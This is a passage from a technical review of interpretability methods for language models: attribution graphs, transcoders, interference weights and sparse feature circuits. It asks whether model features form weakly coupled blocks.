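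Additive scores also restrict what a feature can detect. Suppose a feature's score adds one contribution from each of two numbers. The scores for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as the scores for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. A feature that is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in a single step. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found intermediate features for combinations such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

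The graph for 36 + 59 has one group of features for the last digit of the answer and others for its approximate size. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for the final 6 in the original model, the other last-digit features became weaker, while those for size hardly changed. The model answered 98 instead of 95, so the last digit was wrong but the size was about right. This result from the original model resembles weak coupling between two blocks. But the experiment covered one kind of problem and kept the attention patterns frozen.

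The attribution graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, and a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The features in these graphs are not already grouped, so Ameisen and colleagues sort them by hand, according to their role on the prompt. They tried clustering features by their output directions and by their connections in the graph, but neither method produced all the groups they needed. The groups in their diagrams are therefore not evidence that the features form blocks in Simon's sense.

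### What the graphs leave out

Holding attention patterns constant removes one of the main ways features influence each other. For example, when a text mentions Aunt Sally and later continues "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally" because an attention head finds the earlier "Aunt" and copies the word after it. The attribution graph shows that information came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the head attended to it. Similarly, in a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B but leaves out how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

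Two features with no edge between them can therefore still be strongly coupled. Changing one may change where an attention head attends, and so alter everything the head carries to the other. Normalisation adds weaker links of the same kind. A coupling measure based only on an attribution graph's edges tends to miss both effects.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention patterns by interactions between features and add these to the graphs. The number of interactions makes this difficult. An attention score is a quadratic function of the residual stream, with a weight for each pair of features, one at the query position and one at the key position. If 100 features are active at each position, there are 10,000 pairs of features for every pair of tokens. The effect of one feature also depends on the strength of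 the other, as in the function y = ab from the perturbation experiments.

The graphs omit inactive features too, even when their inactivity matters. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for familiar people and things suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, one has to know why the "can't answer" features are off. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about the invented "Michael Batkin".

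Finally, the error terms, which are the parts of the MLP outputs that the transcoders fail to reproduce, have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. In the original model, these parts also depend on earlier features. Treating them as constants removes this dependence, so some of the missing coupling could be between blocks.

### Interference weights

Some large virtual weights have almost no effect on what the network does. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) attributes this to superposition. If two sets of features overlap in a space with too few dimensions, the weights between them must overlap as well.

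The simplest version of their toy model compresses a list of features x and approximates it as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). The virtual weights are the entries of WᵀW. For three features in two dimensions, with unit-length directions 120° apart and b = 0, the virtual weights are as follows.

| To / from | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Feature 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
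| Feature 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The task needs no links between different features, so the ideal matrix has three separate blocks. In the actual matrix, half of each feature's total weight links it to the other two. Yet the input (1, 0, 0) gives scores of (1, −0.5, −0.5), which the ReLU turns into the correct output, (1, 0, 0). The interference affects the output only when several features are active together, as when the input (1, 1, 0) produces (0.5, 0.5, 0). If the features never occur together, the network behaves as if it were fully decomposable, even though its weights look strongly coupled.

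Interference weights can be as large as useful ones. In another toy model, Olah and colleagues trained a network to imitate a circuit of 128 features in eight completely separate blocks, using only 16 dimensions. The useful and interference weights overlapped strongly in size, so a threshold could not reliably separate them. In the simpler toy model, retraining from a different random start helped distinguish them, because the useful weights were similar in both runs while the interference weights were unrelated.

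In a large language model, testing each virtual weight by deleting it would take far too much computation. Ameisen and colleagues instead multiply each weight by a statistic of how the two features act together. If a_i is the strength of the source and a_j that of the target, the expected residual attribution, or ERA, is the virtual weight times the average of a_i, where tokens on which the target is inactive count as zero. The target-weighted version, TWERA, gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strong:

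TWERA = V_ij × E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j].

The fraction is the average strength of the source, weighted by the strength of the target. Four hypothetical connections to the same target show the advantages and drawbacks of this correction.

| Source feature | Virtual weight | Weighted average strength of source | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Never active with the target | 2 | 0 | 0 |
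| Very strong feature with a tiny weight | 0.02 | 40 | 0.8 |
| Feature that always switches the target off | −5 | 0 | 0 |

TWERA correctly removes the second connection, but it also removes the fourth, which matters because it keeps the two features from being active together. The third connection scores highest, mainly because of the source's strength. Ameisen and colleagues report both problems, noting that TWERA handles inhibition badly and gives high scores to many extremely small virtual weights.

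For a "say a game name" feature, many more of the top connections were interpretable when ranked by TWERA than when ranked by virtual weight. Turner and colleagues regard ERA and TWERA as approximations to a weight's effect on the model's output. They also found that raw virtual weights are sometimes informative. In their small model, the largest weights of a feature for Chinese text connected it to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these connections improved the predictions.

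A matrix of ERA or TWERA values also depends on the texts used to compute it. If one group of features is active only in French novels and another only in Python code, the values between the groups are zero whatever the virtual weights are, and the matrix has two perfect blocks. The network may behave like two separate systems on ordinary text, but strong virtual weights could connect the two groups on a Python file with French comments. Blocks in these matrices may therefore reflect which topics occur together, and one should check them on inputs that mix topics.

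### Circuits that skip steps

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests cross-layer transcoders on a hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer computes the two XORs with two neurons each, and one neuron in the second layer combines them. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly.

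This matters for weak coupling because the network's first layer has two separate blocks, one for a and b and one for c and d, which interact only in the second layer. The lookup table has a feature for each of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true. Each of these features depends on all four inputs, so the replacement loses the original network's separation between the two blocks. The replacement gives the correct output for all 16 possible inputs, and only an intervention on the network, such as deleting the second-layer neuron, reveals the difference.

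The training objective rewards this shortcut. The usual sparsity penalty depends on the length of the vector formed by concatenating all of a feature's output directions. If a feature writes to four layers with directions of length one, this vector has length √4 = 2. Four separate features, each writing to one layer with a direction of length one, have a total length of 4. If all the features activate equally strongly and the penalty is roughly linear, the single feature incurs half the penalty. TopK doesn't penalize length, so an active feature can write to more layers with no added penalty.

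In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders for each layer (per-layer transcoders) had similar numbers across layers. The two kinds also gave different explanations of how Gemma 2 2B recalls the word "sell" in the MIT software licence. The per-layer transcoders included general features for lists of present-tense verbs, and reversing these features turned "sell" into "selling". The paper found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer transcoder, whose explanation made the recall look like pure memorisation. This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody knows Gemma's true circuit.

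Ameisen and colleagues recognise the same risk. Cross-layer transcoders generally shorten the paths from input to output. The average path for one example prompt was 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for per-layer transcoders. Cross-layer transcoders also tend to raise the replacement score, which is the share of influence from the input tokens that reaches the output without passing through an error term. On another example prompt, they scored 0.61 and per-layer transcoders scored 0.37. But on a prompt about capital cities, the per-layer graph showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other from layer to layer, and the cross-layer graph did not. In a dynamic system, such a loop of mutual influence can matter even if one of its links is weak.

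### Neurons in disguise

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, October 2026) reported that many transcoder features are nearly copies of single neurons. It calls a feature a neuron feature if its input and output directions both have a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. Each neuron counts as two candidates because the models have gated MLPs, whose neurons can have positive or negative activations.

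In 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neuron features are a minority of each dictionary but are active far more often than other features, and account for over half of all activations in late layers. Their share of late-layer activations rose from 58% to 83% across Gemma models from 1 to 27 billion parameters. Neuron features are much rarer in early layers.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared the Jacobian of a transcoder with that of the MLP it approximates. Each active feature adds the outer product of its output and input directions to the transcoder's Jacobian, just as each neuron does in an ordinary MLP. In Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians was about 0.3. Neuron features alone reached the same value, while all the other features together reached about 0.05. With the best rescaling, a cosine similarity of 0.3 means that the transcoder's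 Jacobian accounts for 9% of the sum of squares of the MLP's Jacobian, and a similarity of 0.05 corresponds to 0.25%.

These numbers may be too pessimistic, because they count every direction of change equally, including directions in which real activations rarely vary. A transcoder could have the wrong derivative in those directions and still predict the effects of realistic changes. Even so, a transcoder can match an MLP's output well without matching its Jacobian, so sparse or block-like connections between transcoder features are weak evidence about the MLP's own Jacobian.

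Features that do not resemble neurons are also less reproducible. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Two transcoders with about 32,000 features each shared 9,800 features, of which 7,600 were neuron features. Two with a million features each shared only 22,000, of which 10,500 were neuron features. In TopK transcoders, many of the other features had stayed close to their random starting directions, but in the transcoder trained with JumpReLU, a different activation function, most of the features still in use had moved a long way.

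If both ends of a connection are neuron features, the virtual weight approximates the dot product of one neuron's output direction with another's input direction in the original network. A cosine of 0.7 leaves room for large errors, but one can compute the exact value from the neurons. The finding therefore supports using neurons directly, as Arora and colleagues did for subject-verb agreement.

Transcoders still reconstruct an MLP's output better than a selection of its most active neurons does, and they contain features for specific two-word phrases. For 76% of 1,500 such phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase, compared with almost none for neurons. But after Shabalin and Piotrowski added a trained linear map to correct the selected neurons' output, those neurons preserved the model's predictions better than the transcoders did. Some of what transcoders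 reconstruct therefore seems to have little effect on predictions.

Shabalin and Piotrowski mainly study single-layer transcoders. In two cross-layer transcoders, they found that features that wrote more to later layers resembled neurons less, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. This fits the argument that cross-layer connections can be unfaithful, though they call the result preliminary.

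### Better replacements

*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang et al., 2026) improves how a cross-layer transcoder distributes its active features across layers. Ordinary TopK selects the same number of features in every layer, although the middle layers are harder to reconstruct. The new method ranks the features of all layers together and keeps the top 360 for each token. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B.

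| Method | Active features per token | Unexplained variance (%) | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU with a sparsity penalty | 452 | 32.17 | 0.589 |
| TopK in each layer | 360 | 27.64 | 0.577 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07 | 0.617 |

More of the computation now passes through features and less through error terms, but this does not make the circuits more faithful. A lookup table that skips every intermediate step could have a perfect replacement score. The incentive to skip steps also remains, because the ranking multiplies a feature's strength by the combined length of its output directions, which favours features that write to many layers. Zhuo and colleagues found that the third layer received 13.8 active features and the last 0.9. They link the high numbers in early layers to the small penalty for writing to later ones.

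Joint selection also makes features compete across layers, rather than only within a layer as with per-layer TopK. A feature in layer 5 can be excluded because one in layer 30 is selected instead, although later layers never influence earlier ones in the original network.

A different approach is to train features whose connections are easier to follow. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) train the active features at each layer to predict those at the next. They measure how much of each feature's total absolute virtual weight belongs to its five strongest connections. In eight language models, features in adjacent layers corresponded more closely with their method than with comparable ones. They warn that virtual weights measure potential coupling, not exact causal contributions, and that their training objective partly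 overlaps with this measure. Concentrated connections, like the nonzero entries of a sparse Jacobian, need not form blocks.

### From the replacement to the original

Using a replacement model to study coupling in the original network requires knowing how well it predicts the effects of interventions on that network. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both models and found that the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Even with the best rescaling, the predicted effect therefore misses about 36% of the squared effect in the original network. The differences grew considerably over later layers. If weak coupling means that only 10% of a feature's influence leaves its block, this error is too large for the replacement model to confirm weak coupling, because much of the missing effect could cross between blocks.

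The graphs are more reliable for finding connections worth testing. In the 18-layer model, the strength of influence between two features in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) used transcoder circuits to study how Qwen-3 models choose between "a" and "an". When the next noun should be "accountant", the circuit contains features for accountants that activate a "say an" feature. Removing such planning features made the correct "an" less likely, and multiplying their strength by five made it more likely. Multiplying random features did not help. The effects were much smaller when Hanna and Ameisen kept all other features fixed, so most of the influence passed through intermediate features, as the circuit predicted.

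Interventions like these confirm that strong connections exist. Testing only the connections in a pruned graph cannot establish weak coupling, which requires that there be no strong connections between blocks. The graphs also omit attention patterns and inactive features and treat errors as constants, so finding no edges between two groups is weak evidence that the groups are separate in the original network.

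Blocks in a replacement model are best treated as hypotheses about the original network. To test one, a researcher could alter a whole block of features in the original network, let attention and normalisation adjust, and use the transcoder's encoder to measure the change in every other block, including features that were inactive before. This measurement would not use the decoder or the virtual weights. If the other blocks hardly changed across many inputs, that would be evidence of weak coupling in the original network, even if the transcoder computes its outputs differently.

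## Studies of single tasks: sparse feature circuits

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) studies single tasks in Pythia-70M. The method keeps the original network instead of replacing parts of it, rewrites its activations as SAE features, and identifies which features matter for the task. It uses the same derivatives as a Jacobian between features, but weights each one by its contribution to the task. The version presented at ICLR (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) adds a larger model, Gemma-2-2B.

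### Features and errors as nodes

Marks and colleagues place SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer. Each SAE splits an activation vector x into

x = x̂ + ε,

where x̂ is the SAE's weighted sum of feature directions and ε is the reconstruction error. Because the sum includes ε, it equals x exactly, so the network still computes what it did before. The nodes of the graph are the features and the errors, each at a particular token position.

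Marks and colleagues hold ε constant when they differentiate with respect to a feature. If they instead recomputed ε as x minus the reconstruction after changing the feature, the change in ε would cancel the change in the reconstruction, and every derivative would be zero.

A task consists of pairs of prompts and a metric m. For example, the prompts might be "The teacher" and "The teachers", with m = log P(are) − log P(is). To measure the importance of a node a, one runs the network on the first ("clean") prompt but gives a the value it has on the second ("patch") prompt. The resulting change in m is the node's indirect effect. Measuring it for every node would take one run per node, so attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from derivatives:

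effect of a ≈ (∂m/∂a) × (a_patch − a_clean).

This estimate takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Like any prediction from a derivative, it can be inaccurate for large changes. In Pythia-70M it was accurate for most nodes, but it underestimated the effects of nodes in the first MLP and the early residual stream. Marks and colleagues therefore used integrated gradients, with ten points between the two values.

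"Sparse Feature Circuits" then averages each node's effect over all pairs and keeps the nodes whose average exceeds a threshold in absolute value. If a feature raises m by 0.2 on half of the pairs and lowers it by 0.2 on the other half, its average effect is zero, so this step removes it even though it changes m on every pair.

### A Jacobian entry inside each edge

The weight of an edge from an earlier node u to a later node d is

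weight = (∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u) × (u_patch − u_clean).

If u and d are features, the middle factor is an entry of the Jacobian. The first factor measures how much d affects the output, and the last measures how much u differs between the two prompts. Four hypothetical edges show how these two factors can outweigh the Jacobian entry.

| Edge | Jacobian entry | Change in u | Effect of d on m | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
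| Ordinary | 0.4 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| u is the same on both prompts | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| d does not affect the verb | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Tiny entry, large change in u | 0.005 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.025 |

Marks and colleagues used a threshold of 0.01 on the edge weights for several circuits. That threshold keeps the first and last edges. The same threshold on the Jacobian entries would keep the first three and delete the last.

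Edge weights also do not depend on the units of u and d. Rescaling either one changes the Jacobian entry, but the product of the other two factors changes by the inverse amount, so the edge weight stays the same.

Edges between the residual streams of successive layers need a correction, because u can also influence d through the attention and MLP nodes in between. Suppose the total derivative of d with respect to u is 0.9. Suppose also that each unit of u raises an MLP feature by 2, and each unit of that feature raises d by 0.3. The indirect path contributes 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, leaving 0.3 for the direct edge. In general, the correction subtracts a product of Jacobians for each intermediate node.

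### The agreement circuits

Marks and colleagues tested the method on subject-verb agreement in four kinds of sentence. In the simplest, the verb follows the subject directly. In others, a phrase separates them, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete".

They measured how well a circuit C accounts for the behaviour of the whole model M by

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

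Here m(C) is the average metric when every node outside the circuit has its average activation, and m(∅) is the metric when all nodes have theirs. If m is 3 for the full model, 2 for the circuit and 1 with all nodes averaged, faithfulness is 0.5. Completeness applies the same formula to everything except the circuit, so its ideal value is 0. The tests skip the first third of each circuit because early nodes often respond to particular words, which differ between the examples used to find a circuit and those used to test it.

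About 100 feature nodes accounted for most of the performance in Pythia-70M, and about 500 in Gemma-2-2B. With neurons as nodes, it took around 1,500 in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to account for half of the performance. Replacing only a few feature nodes with their average values eliminated performance on the task, while the same effect took hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma. Arora and colleagues later showed that much of the features' advantage came from using the coordinates of the MLP output as neurons.

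Faithfulness here tests only the choice of nodes. All connections between the remaining nodes stay in place, including those below the edge threshold, so a high score does not show that those weaker connections are unimportant. Arora and colleagues did test edges, between the 1,000 neurons with the highest attribution scores. Keeping about 10% of the candidate edges gave a faithfulness of over 80%, but this still left tens of thousands of edges for a simple grammatical task.

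The circuits that Marks and colleagues interpreted by hand are small partly because they explain little of the models' behavior. The circuits for subject-verb agreement across a relative clause have 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, and both have a faithfulness of 0.21. In both models, some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect the end of the clause, and the models use them to carry the subject's number to that point. The Pythia circuit shares over 85% of its features with the circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase, such as "The secretaries near the cars".

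### What the error nodes carry

An error node counts as one node, but it is a vector with 512 coordinates in Pythia-70M. Although the errors account for 1% to 15% of the variance of Pythia's activations, removing the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupted the model and limited the faithfulness that any circuit could reach. Removing those of the attention layers and MLPs did less damage. Shi and colleagues conclude that the circuits rely on these uninterpreted errors, and that reconstruction accuracy does not show how much the model's behaviour depends on them.

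Error nodes also make coupling harder to measure. Unlike those in attribution graphs, they have incoming as well as outgoing edges, so they can pass influence from one group of features to another. Two groups with no direct edges between them may look separate in a diagram of features but still be strongly coupled through an error node. One can't simply assign the node to either group, because it may contain information that belongs to both.

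### Editing a classifier

Marks and colleagues used a circuit to remove an unwanted cue from a classifier, with a method they call SHIFT. They trained the classifier to distinguish biographies of professors from those of nurses, but all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so it could succeed by using gender alone. They found the classifier's circuit, read examples of text for each feature, and set to zero the features they judged irrelevant to profession. These were 55 of 67 in Pythia and 43 of 46 in Gemma.

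The table shows results on a balanced test set. Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answers match the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The worst group is the combination of gender and profession with the lowest accuracy.

| Classifier | Pythia: gender (%) | Pythia: worst group (%) | Gemma: gender (%) | Gemma: worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.4 | 24.4 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
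| Random features removed | 87.5 | 24.4 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Chosen features removed | 54.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| Chosen features removed, then retrained | 52.0 | 89.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Neurons most important for gender averaged | 73.2 | 41.5 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Trained on balanced data | 49.4 | 91.9 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

Retraining changed only the final linear classifier and used the original, unbalanced data. Its success shows that the edited activations still contained enough information to identify profession. Gender and profession were therefore fairly separable in the features. The neurons most important for gender, however, also helped to identify profession.

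This is encouraging for weak coupling, but the experiment measured only the classifier's answers, not how much removing the gender features changed the strengths of the profession features. Shi and colleagues also point out that the experiment covers one dataset and one cue, that the person choosing the features knew the task, and that there is no comparison with a direction trained to detect gender. The comparison with neurons is confounded because the features were set to zero and the neurons to their averages.

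### Do circuits recur, and do they belong to one task?

A faithful circuit might vary from example to example, or it might contain features that every task needs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested both possibilities on six tasks and five models with up to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were addition, Boolean logic, two sets of science questions, a multiple-choice question about an object's colour, and indirect object identification, in which the model is given a text where Bilbo and Frodo speak and Bilbo then gives something away, and has to name Frodo as the recipient.

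For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores. In the main comparison, a task's circuit consists of the units that appear in at least half of these sets. They then calculated three measures:

- Reuse is the average share of an example's units that belong to the task's circuit.
- Necessity is the extra accuracy lost by removing the circuit instead of a random set of the same size and composition, as a share of the original accuracy.
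- The specificity gap is the accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit, minus the average loss from removing the circuits of the other five tasks.

When the units were whole attention heads and MLPs, the circuits were consistent but not specific. Median reuse was 88.6%, and the specificity gap averaged only 0.7 percentage points. Circuits of individual neurons had a median reuse of 3.9% and a gap of 29.4 points. Replacing removed activations with averages instead of zeros led to the same conclusions.

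Li and Subramani repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B with SAE features from the residual stream after each of its 26 layers. They held the reconstruction errors fixed and selected the top 10% only from features with non-zero scores.

| Units | Number in the model | Reuse (%) | Specificity gap (% of original accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLPs | 234 | 91 to 100, depending on the task | −0.2 |
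| Neurons | 239,616 | 9.4 on average | 29.7 |
| SAE features | 425,984 | 17.3 on average | 28.3 |

The feature circuits averaged 226 features, against 2,242 neurons for the neuron circuits, and were about equally necessary. They were only slightly more consistent, mostly because of addition, where reuse was 41%, against 4% for the neuron circuits. Using SAEs with four times as many features made little difference.

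Indirect object identification shows why low reuse matters. Removing the 256 features in the task's circuit left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own top features made the correct name over 100,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples. A fixed set of blocks would have to include all of these varying features, even for one narrow task.

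The specificity gap does not show that the tasks are separate. On the four tasks where circuits mattered, removing another task's circuit still lowered accuracy by 26% to 31% of its original value. Part of this loss could be general damage. Removing addition's own circuit eliminated all of its accuracy, but necessity was at most 0.75, so removing a random set must have eliminated at least 25%. For the other three tasks, the same calculation gives a loss of at most 15% from removing a random set. Removing another task's circuit therefore seems to do more than general damage on those three tasks, although the circuits also differ in size.

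The circuits also depend on the attribution method. Li and Subramani compared integrated gradients with the method that Arora and colleagues used. For the same task, the two methods produced circuits of attention heads and MLPs that overlapped by 0.23 on average, where 1 means identical. The circuits that integrated gradients produced for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

### What a small circuit can show about coupling

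Some experiments on single tasks do find parts that researchers can change separately. Arora and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They sorted 23 neurons from a larger circuit into six groups by hand. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, so it could still name a capital when the state changed. Scaling five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in line with their supposed roles.

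A small circuit is much weaker evidence, because the choice of task can make a dense network look sparse. Suppose a network has 100 input features and 100 output features, and every entry of the Jacobian between them is 0.1. The prompts in a pair differ in only two input features, by 1 each, and the metric is the sum of three output features. Then six edges have a weight of 0.1 and the other 9,994 have a weight of zero. The circuit has five nodes and perfect faithfulness and completeness, even though the network has no blocks.

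Two circuits that share no nodes do not have to belong to separate blocks. For example, a second task in the same network could involve two other inputs and three other outputs. The two circuits would not overlap, but changing the first task's inputs would affect the second task's outputs as much as the first task's outputs. Circuits can also share features in a network that does have blocks. The two agreement circuits in Pythia may share most of their features because both lie in a single block that handles agreement.

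A direct test would change all the features in one task's circuit and measure the strengths of the features in another task's circuit. Li and Subramani come close to this, but they measure accuracy on the other task, which can stay the same even when the strengths of that task's features change.

### What a task adds to the Jacobian

Task-based methods have an important advantage over the Jacobian alone because they measure what matters to behaviour. A task also helps settle how weak the coupling must be. Fisher and Ando noted that this depends on the accuracy one wants, and a metric such as the probability of the correct verb provides a concrete standard for that accuracy.

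Studying many tasks would make the results depend less on any one of them. Marks and colleagues automatically sorted text into thousands of groups according to Pythia's internal state, and found a circuit for each group. In one group, the model predicts "to" before a verb. The circuit for this group contains two mechanisms, one for words that "to" can follow directly, as in "excited to", and another for objects, as in "asked us to". Both mechanisms influence the last layer without fully merging.

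One could add up the absolute edge weights over all these groups and search the resulting matrix for blocks. Taking absolute values before averaging would stop opposite effects from cancelling, and keeping the weak edges would show whether their total is large. Marks and colleagues do not report such a search. The result would still depend on the range of texts and on the metric. For example, if the metric were the probability of the next token, the weights would not reflect features that matter only for later tokens.
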